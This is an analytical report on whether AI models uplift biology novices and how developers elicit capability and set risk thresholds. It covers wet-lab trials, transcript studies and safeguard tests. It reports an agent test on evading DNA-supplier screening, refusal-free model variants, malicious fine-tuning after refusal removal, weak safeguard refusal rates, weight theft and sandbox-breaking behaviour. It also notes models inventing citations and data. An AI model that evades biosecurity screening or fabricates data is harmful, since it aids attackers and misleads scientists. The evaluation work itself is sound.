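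The trial's three core tasks, out of five in total, were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows the success rates and their ratio, where a ratio above 1 means the group with models had the higher success rate. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

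| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

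The interval for the core tasks is wide enough that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. One or two lucky participants could have reversed the result.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both the novices and the models.

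### Signs of a smaller benefit

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. If they had made no difference, a gap this large favouring them would have arisen by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one favourable result among them is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

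After seeing the results, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is about an 86% chance that language models help at all.

People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the group without models reached each step, except the final one in joining DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

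A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar outcome. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a test protein, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The people with the model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the model delayed some of them. A trial that small would detect only very large effects. With five people in each group, even four successes against one could easily be due to chance.

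### Poor advice or poor questions?

The gap between the written tests and the laboratory has two main explanations. The models may have been worse at coaching beginners than their scores suggested, or they may have been able to help but novices using an ordinary chat window failed to elicit that help. In the second case, a more skilled user could have got much more from the same models, and the trial understates what the models could do.

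Several details suggest the novices didn't get the most out of the models. Some barely used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR, in a post by a co-author of the trial, adds that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well.

People who used the models more or uploaded more images did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the estimate for heavy use was positive and very uncertain, so a link is still possible. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

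Some of what the novices needed may be hard to put into text. Both those with access to models and those without named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them and what healthy cells look like. Between weeks two and eight, novices with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

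### What the transcripts show

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the participants' conversations with the models. It begins with a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. The right choice followed from the sequences they had been given, so a model should have been able to help.

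Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, but only 12 people finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the requests as correct, although many of them were for several pieces, only some of which were right. Counting them as correct made it look as if most people had failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

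That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and didn't finish, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that couldn't succeed.

The models caused at least some of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. A lack of practical skill can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-2025 models were unreliable at a problem that someone could solve entirely at a computer.

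Correct plans might still not have changed the main result much. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. In the trial, a third of those who finished it also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 77 would have completed all three, or roughly 10%. That is higher than the 6.6% with the internet alone, but far below the 27% that forecasters expected.

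This estimate could be too high, because people who chose the right plan may have been more careful in general. It could also be too low if wrong advice held people back in the other tasks. The figures don't include the internet group, which may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often. In that case, the models were no worse than a search engine at this step.

### Which errors could better tools or training remove?

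Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do, so some of the failures probably depended on how people prompted the models. The table sorts the trial's main problems by what might fix them.

| Problem | What might help | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose the wrong DNA pieces or method | Software that checks a plan against the sequences, or a newer model | The user still has to supply the right information |
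| The user asked vaguely or left out context | A model that asks for missing details, or more practice | Everyone had already had four hours of training |
| The user didn't notice that the advice was wrong | A second model or a program that checks it | Many laboratory problems have no quick check |
| The user made a mistake by hand or misjudged the cells | Demonstrations, practice and feedback on photographs | People who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells |

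Planning errors look the easiest to remove. Hong and colleagues note that biology systems released since the trial make far fewer mistakes when analysing sequences. The skills needed overlap with programming, so commercial work on coding could bring further improvements.

OpenAI's specialised training raised the score on LabWorkBench by 7.4 points, which suggests that training can also improve practical advice. But that test measures answers to research questions, and a better answer doesn't help someone who leaves the important detail out of their question.

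### The same models at a computer

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices with many of the same models on work they could do entirely at a computer. It reports that access to models made novices about four times as accurate (a ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers came mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio.

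Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people who had studied science or engineering and could program did longer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

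Experts attempted four of the eight sets without models, and novices with models outscored them on three of those four. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ratios can also make gains from a low score look large. A rise from 5% to 21% is roughly fourfold, but most answers are still wrong. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results may not apply to novices in general.

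The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, decided which facts matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of that before the model can start to help. The beginner then has to carry out the advice, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin the result.

### When a model outscores its user

In many of these computer tasks, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. On the question sets, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a plain prompt with no worked examples, which is about the least effort a tester can make. The novices got less out of the models than this prompt did, even though they had plenty of time, several models to compare and, in some cases, experience with writing prompts.

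Suppose a model scores 60% alone and a novice using it scores 50%. The novice must have lost points, perhaps by rewording a question badly or rejecting a correct answer. Taking the novice's 50% as the limit of the model's ability would underestimate it by at least ten points. The model's 60% would overestimate what that novice could do with it by ten points, so the elicitation gap for such an actor is negative.

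A threat actor could close that gap on a test by copying each question into the model and accepting its answer. This works less well in a laboratory, where the user has to write the questions and can't easily tell which answers to trust.

Users can also limit what a model achieves in hacking. In the live contest described earlier, players' poor prompts were often the main bottleneck. But a hacking agent can run commands, read the errors and try again on its own. In most laboratories, a person still has to do the work and report the results to the model, so an unskilled user limits it for longer. Automated laboratories could reduce that limit, though they can also check who their customers are.

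### Agents that run biology software

Some biology tasks require no manual work, so an agent can attempt them from start to finish. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose and run specialist biology programs. One exercise was to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein that biologists use as a visible marker. Others involved proteins from viruses.

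The models were good at naming a program for a given job, and many scored around 80%. They did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of program it called for. They could also run the programs, but most couldn't do it every time. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes while working unsupervised.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they put in the prompt. More detail generally helped with the fluorescent protein, but many models seemed to do worse with it on one of the virus proteins, probably because it was unrelated to the mistakes they were making. An actor who knows a lot of biology may therefore gain less than expected from sharing that knowledge with an agent. Someone good at building scaffolds might gain more, because a better scaffold can catch data-handling errors.

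Refusals affected the results too, since the best closed models often declined questions that involved some risk, or a filter stopped them.

A September 2026 test gives clearer evidence that agents have abilities they don't use on their own. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test from LABBench2, gave agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

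A tester who saw only the 41% would underestimate what Astra could do for a user who can supply such a hint. An experienced biologist sometimes could, but a novice would rarely know what to hint at. The score is also low partly because of how Reilly and colleagues, who work at the company Gamow Labs, designed the test. They reworked any task that a model solved too easily and graded answers against the laboratory's actual decision, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

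### Would newer models help more?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Such trials are slow. METR says that a team of four spent more than a year on this one, and that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

The transcript study is the best sign that a new trial would come out differently. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. That is plausible for planning errors such as choosing the wrong DNA. It is harder to guess how much newer models would help with everything else, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

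Other recent results come from work on paper or at a computer. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists who used models to plan work on dangerous biological scenarios earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models with search and coding tools could do a growing share of sensitive laboratory planning, including designing feasible procedures. The institute has also done some hands-on work, but Hong and colleagues list it among studies that were small or short.

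Developers have started to build tests that look more like ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that existing tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. If so, those tests could overstate how useful models are in a laboratory.

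### Do biology tests err high or low?

There is strong evidence that written tests overstate the practical help given by the models of mid-2025. o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on their own subject, but novices who could use it did no better at the core tasks than novices who couldn't. Forecasters who knew about the test scores had wrongly expected a large benefit. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results.

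The trial may also have exaggerated how far novices could get by themselves. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use the result of one in the next. A real attacker would have to manage without this support, and a model that helps with single tasks might not help enough with the whole process.

In other ways, the trial may have understated how useful the models could be to a real attacker. Participants could use them only during study hours and had eight weeks to learn. An attacker could practise for longer, or use tools somebody else had built for the purpose. METR notes that such tools may take months to appear after a model's release. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

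A written test can understate what a model knows, because the testers gave it no tools, and at the same time overstate what a beginner could do with that knowledge. Adding ten points to the score would correct for the missing tools but would overstate the beginner's chances even more.

The size of the error also matters less if uplift in a laboratory translates only partly into danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Their estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw the completed trial's results and each other's forecasts. But they could still be wrong, especially about an event with so few precedents.

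Tests could easily understate how much a model helps experienced biologists. An expert can ask precise questions, reject bad advice and do the practical work, and so would be able to use more of the model's knowledge in the lab. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern help to experts. No wet-lab trial seems to have measured this help, and METR expects such a trial to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

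## Do developers already allow for the gap when they judge risk?

A low biology score doesn't always lead to a low risk rating. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have applied biology safeguards to models that they couldn't show were dangerous, because they couldn't rule out the danger. A capability that tests missed matters much less if the developer already treats the model as past a threshold. But both companies still cite weak results as evidence that their models fall short of the second, higher threshold.

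### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its Level 3 safety standard, which is stricter than the Level 2 standard it chose for Claude Sonnet 4. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could help people make weapons, but the model's knowledge of the field had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that using the stricter standard was "precautionary and provisional".

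OpenAI reasoned in the same way that July about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code for its user. In its report *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the product as High for biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and rated it below High for hacking.

Google was slower to take this approach. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro below its first critical level for weapons because no Gemini model consistently got through the key bottlenecks. It reached a similar verdict on Gemini 3 in November 2025. In *Gemini 3*, thezvi quotes its finding that the model's answers were accurate but lacked the detail a threat actor would need. A better prompt might have drawn out some of that detail, so uneven elicitation could have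 affected Google's judgement about even the first threshold.

Google's position changed with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the first critical level in both biology and hacking. The table shows how the three companies' ratings have changed. The companies define their levels differently, so their ratings aren't directly comparable.

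| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Below the first critical level | Below the first critical level, but past an early alert |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High, as a precaution | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Possibly near the first critical level | Possibly near the first critical level |
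| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the second threshold, CB-2 | Below the top level, Tier 2 |

OpenAI's models reached High capability in biology before they did in hacking, but they are now a level higher in hacking. OpenAI was cautious about hacking too, announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its next model. By the time it released Astra in September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

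OpenAI could settle the question in about a month partly because testers can watch a model hack. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The High threshold for biology depends on what a novice could do with the model's help, which is much harder to observe. A year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 High in biology as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its mind.

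### How much error the first threshold can absorb

GPT-5.6 Sol scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four sets of laboratory questions. On the fourth, which covers errors in published procedures, it scored 43.5% against a threshold of 54%. Even if better elicitation raised that score to 55%, the rating would stay the same, because OpenAI already treats the model as High.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was in a similar position. It scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and below the scores of two older Claude models. Anthropic (2026) found that its answers were shorter than those of one of the older models and often skipped small steps that earned marks. Asking for more detail might have raised the score past 0.80. Anthropic already treated the model as past CB-1, its first threshold,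 so the lost marks did not matter.

The early precautionary ratings may have overstated the risk. The results of the eight-week laboratory trial would have given a developer that waited for proof of uplift little reason to apply safeguards that summer. But the trial couldn't rule out a moderate uplift, and its results came months after the companies had to decide.

Precaution is less useful for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore had to rely on low scores even at the first threshold.

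### What developers disclose about elicitation

Safety reports describe elicitation unevenly, which makes it hard to tell how much capability the tests missed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared several developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that none did well at detailing the elicitation conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites "maximum verbosity" as an example of what one OpenAI report disclosed about its biology setup. That setting makes a model write longer answers, but it doesn't give the model a laboratory's software or several days to work.

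The next table compares more recent disclosures. OpenAI's laboratory questions relate to its High threshold, and its design tests relate to its Critical threshold. Anthropic's tests cover both of its thresholds. A blank cell means the test description gives no detail.

| | OpenAI's laboratory questions (GPT-5.6) | OpenAI's biological design tests (GPT-5.6) | Anthropic's biology tests (Mythos 5) | OpenAI's hacking tests (GPT-6 Astra) |
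|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scaffold** | | | Agent setup for some tasks | Codex, with up to 64 subordinate agents |
| **Tools** | | Python and web search in one test, a computer and browser in another | Web search, research tools and scientific software | Web access and debugging tools |
| **Attempts** | | 4 on protein binding | 8 on RNA design | 4 or 5 on some tests |
| **Refusals** | Counted as correct in a second score on one test | | Helpful-only version for most tests with human experts | |
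| **Fine-tuning for the test** | | | | |
| **Human experts** | Provided comparison scores | Helped to set thresholds | Worked with the model in teams | Set the task but did not steer |
| **Longest time stated** | | | 24 hours | 41 hours |

The first column has the most blanks. OpenAI says it tried scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" in its tests of GPT-5.6, but it doesn't say which tests those were. The laboratory questions are also the tests closest to coaching a novice. The pattern is therefore what we would expect if elicitation effort were uneven, but the harm is limited because OpenAI already applies the High safeguards.

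The biology tests for the higher thresholds look more like hacking tests because they use tools, repeated attempts and long runs. Anthropic's biology tests go further than OpenAI's browser test in one respect, because Anthropic let experts guide the model, which OpenAI's security experts could not do. None of the four columns includes fine-tuning a model to do better on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

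Most other companies have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the written safety policies of 12 developers. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each, on justifying that their elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers, but five companies scored 0%. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on allowing for later improvements from fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds, with 50% each, while seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less.

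These ratings measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague policy could still test carefully. OpenAI's 90% rating doesn't mean that it used every method in its policy on every model. But if a company has made no written commitment on elicitation, outsiders have little reason to assume it allows for the gap.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

An outside tester can check whether a developer has missed something. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and also had access to a helpful-only version of the model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

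Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's sets of written questions, and it outscored every model SecureBio had tested before on three of them. It improved most on GPT-5.5's score on questions that require expertise only a handful of specialists have, where it scored 68%, about nine points higher.

Sol scored about the same on that test without the Codex harness. On virology, it got roughly 54% without Codex, close to the 55.5% OpenAI reported from its own run. A scaffold therefore seems to add little to scores on written biology questions, at least for this model, so OpenAI may have missed less capability than the blanks in its column suggest.

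Refusals made a bigger difference when Sol worked as an agent. In a protein-design exercise, it did better than any other model on every step it attempted, but it refused to do the highest-level planning. In another test, an agent had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. The version meant for release refused outright, while the version without refusals set a new record. SecureBio's staff also questioned the version without refusals and found that it gave experts meaningful help, although a person still had to contribute because its judgement was poor.

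SecureBio's results also show that precaution has limits even at the first threshold, where a High rating leads a developer to add safeguards. When SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards after the limited release, the model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90%.

### Falling short of the second threshold

At the second threshold, developers argue that a model isn't capable enough, so it matters more if their tests miss something. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It placed the model below CB-2 mainly because the model was weak at coming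 up with ideas and recovering from serious mistakes.

The strongest evidence the other way came from a defensive exercise in which teams had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

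Anthropic thought this suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but six teams are too few to show it reliably. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result would also be quite possible if the specialists still had a small advantage.

Some of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 may come from how people used it. Expert testers complained that it invented citations and data and lost track of requirements in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better prompts and scaffolds could reduce both problems. In its chemistry tests, the model helped more when the user had more expertise and worked harder at elicitation. But Anthropic doesn't predict a similar improvement in the model's weak ideas, which better scaffolds may be unable to fix.

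One test shows how extra effort can change a result. Models had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones, with two hours for running tools and a limit of one million tokens. Anthropic also tried giving each model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts. With these additions, Mythos 5 did better on every measure except its predictions across the full set of sequences. The reports may have helped more than the extra time, but an attacker who kept notes on past attempts would have the same advantage.

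*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a similar concern, that the next model may have been under-elicited. The reviewers estimate that human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the resources the model had. They recommend giving the model a larger budget or plotting how its score changes as the budget grows. They also point out that much of the case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. Even so, they agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2.

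Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from a new exercise with expert teams, in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed the teams' significant practical problems partly to the product and its tools. Better software might have raised the scores, though probably not to 10. The model also overestimated how original its ideas were, which more reliable tools might not fix.

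Outside scrutiny may have improved a little. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as pre-release testers. Frontier Design had also been involved in the crop exercise. It still isn't clear what would count as crossing CB-2. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it, much as METR had asked OpenAI for its criteria for High.

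OpenAI gives clearer numbers for its Critical threshold. It used three design tests for GPT-5.6, and Sol fell short on all of them. On Dyno's viral-shell test, Sol's ranking of the variants had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results (1 would be a perfect match), below the threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528. A modest gain from better elicitation could take Sol past the threshold on this test.

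On the second test, predicting which proteins will bind to a target, Sol scored 7.6% against a threshold of 30%. Each question offered five candidates, exactly one of which worked, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many to choose. Someone who knew that only one worked would have a 59% chance of guessing it at least once in four random tries. If the scoring required an exact answer, a model that chose two candidates would fail even when one was correct. The instructions could therefore partly explain the low score, though they are realistic, since a real designer wouldn't know the number either. Extra computation doesn't seem to help, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

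Hacking ratings have the same problem at the top level. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is below Tier 2, which requires a model to run hacking operations entirely by itself, develop new attacks and adapt to stay inside a network. thezvi reports that Mythos exploited 341 of the 869 flaws in ExploitGym, or 39%. Astra exploited 42% on the same benchmark, and OpenAI rates it Critical. The companies' definitions and test setups differ, so both ratings could be right. But a developer's choice of threshold can affect its rating more than a few points of missed capability.

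### Acting before a threshold

Developers can also take precautions at the second threshold without declaring that a model has crossed it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added Fable 5's broad biology classifiers even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this more systematic by adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks a model removes.

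The classifiers protect only against people who use the model through Anthropic, not against someone who steals the weights, and Anthropic kept its existing Level 3 security. It thought a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biology capabilities without the safeguards, though it didn't believe such states were making this a priority. An error at the second threshold could be serious here, since states are well placed to use expert-level help.

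At OpenAI, the hacking rating now provides some protection against theft. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. When OpenAI realised that Astra might be Critical for hacking, it encrypted copies of the model, tightened access to them and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Those measures make the weights harder to steal, whether the thief wants them for hacking or biology. If OpenAI has underestimated Astra's biology capabilities, the mistake adds less to the risk from theft than it would for a model rated High in both fields, but it could still leave the safeguards against biological misuse by ordinary users too weak.

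## How can evaluators correct for uneven elicitation?

Evaluators can correct for uneven elicitation by testing the neglected capabilities more thoroughly, or by estimating how much capability their tests still miss and allowing for it. More thorough testing gives better evidence, but it takes time and scarce experts. Making an allowance takes almost no effort once there is an estimate, though a poor estimate makes the allowance unreliable. Developers will usually need both, since even thorough testers can't show that they have found everything a model can do.

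### Sorting a model's failures

Biology testers start further behind than hacking testers, so giving both the same number of hours wouldn't make their tests equally good. A better rule is to keep working in each field until the only failures left are those that further work doesn't fix. METR has published guidelines that could serve this purpose, although it wrote them mainly for tests of autonomous agents.

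Testers start with one set of tasks for practice and hold back another for the final test. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffold they have, and run it on the practice tasks. Then they read the record of each failure and sort the failures into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability, and a simple fix works on almost every task. Examples are software bugs, refusals, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
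- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. A model may reason badly about a difficult technical idea, or lose track of something it read earlier.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

The testers fix every spurious failure and try to reduce the others with training or a better scaffold. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the held-out tasks to check whether the improvements work beyond the practice set. If a spurious failure turns up, they fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected, but they can fix tradeoffs, or leave those too if they made a reasonable attempt to fix them during practice.

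Suppose a team wants to know how well a model can plan experiments on baker's yeast. Each task gives the model a list of equipment, the bookings for a shared incubator and a deadline, and asks for a week's timetable. During practice, the team finds that its scaffold cuts off the end of the equipment list, and that the model sometimes refuses because it misidentifies the yeast as dangerous. Both failures are spurious. The model also gets some sums wrong when it doesn't use a tool. Making it use Python for all arithmetic prevents these mistakes but wastes tokens on trivial sums, so this is a tradeoff. The model also often plans Friday's work as if the clean flasks it used up on Tuesday were still available. Keeping a running inventory helps only a little, so the team treats this as a real failure.

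The model succeeds at 16 of 40 held-out tasks, or 40%. The team reads the records of the 24 failures and classes ten as real, five as tradeoffs and nine as spurious. The nine spurious failures occurred because the scaffold misread the dates in some of the incubator bookings. After the team fixes the dates and reruns those nine tasks, the model succeeds at six, which raises its score to 55%. Counting all nine as successes without rerunning them would have given 62.5%. Without reading the records, the team would have reported 40% and might have blamed the model.

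METR adds some checks. An outsider can read the records to check that the testers classified each failure correctly. Poor results on easy tasks suggest a fault in the setup, and a much better score on the practice tasks than on the final test suggests that the testers fitted their setup too closely to the practice tasks. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

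METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. They would also be harder to follow in a laboratory. METR expects an attentive person with no special knowledge to be able to spot most spurious failures. That is realistic when the task is to plan a yeast experiment's timetable, but when a cell culture dies, even an expert may not know whether the model, the user or the cells caused it. The procedure therefore suits planning and data analysis much better than coaching someone through lab work.

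AISI has its researchers record failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the same attempts. Such records could save a small biology team a lot of time. The team probably couldn't just borrow the hacking team's methods, though, because AISI finds that elicitation techniques often transfer poorly between tasks.

### Training on harmless tasks

Testers can also train a model on harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones. Computing costs shouldn't prevent this. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

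Good tasks are harder to find. For coaching, a second AI model could play a beginner who leaves out important details, and the model being trained could earn points for asking about them. But the simulated beginner might not make the mistakes real beginners make, so testers would still need to try the trained model with people.

A small gain from such training would be only weak evidence that the model has little hidden ability left. Once gpt-oss's refusals had been removed, malicious fine-tuning added little to its biology scores, but the training data may have been too poor to raise them further. Harmless tasks also leave out anything specific to dangerous organisms.

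AI models could help build scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which capable models built scaffolds for weaker ones, with large and reliable gains. The results depended mainly on how capable the builder was and how much effort it used. If testers gave the same builder equal budgets for hacking and biology, they would remove some of the difference caused by one field having more human engineers. But the study's tasks tested reasoning about what other people believe, not science. Gains also shrank as the tested model got stronger, so the method may help least with a developer's newest model.

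### Testing what customers use

A biology evaluation should include the products that scientists already use. Hindustan Times describes a project in which about 2,000 agents running on GPT-Rosalind analysed data from some 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Evaluators can't find out what a system like that can do by giving one model written questions.

Testers could run the general model with and without OpenAI's biology plugin, then do the same with GPT-Rosalind-6, the commercial biology model. They would also need a helpful-only version of GPT-Rosalind-6, because the commercial version still refuses some questions. If the plugin raises a model's score by ten points, the test without it understates what anyone who can install the plugin could get from the model by at least that much.

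Agent tests can also show which part of a job needs more work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes one test, ABLE, in which agents used AI protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long workflow. Better planning software might help those agents more than another design tool would.

### Better-prepared users

The Active Site trial found little benefit for novices who had only four hours of training in using models. A new trial could add a group that practises with the models for several weeks and then uses software made for laboratory coaching. Comparing that group with one using an ordinary chat window would directly estimate how much benefit the usual setup misses.

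A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. Three groups would need about 600 people, roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited. Researchers could recruit fewer people if they measured how far each person got instead of counting only those who finished the task, but progress through the early steps is weaker evidence of danger than finishing it.

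Finding people who can run a trial like the Active Site one is harder than funding it. METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Once the participants are in place, adding another model costs little, so METR suggests testing several together, perhaps twice a year, and using written tests for the releases in between. That could work for a model whose developer can tighten the safeguards later, but the trial results would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

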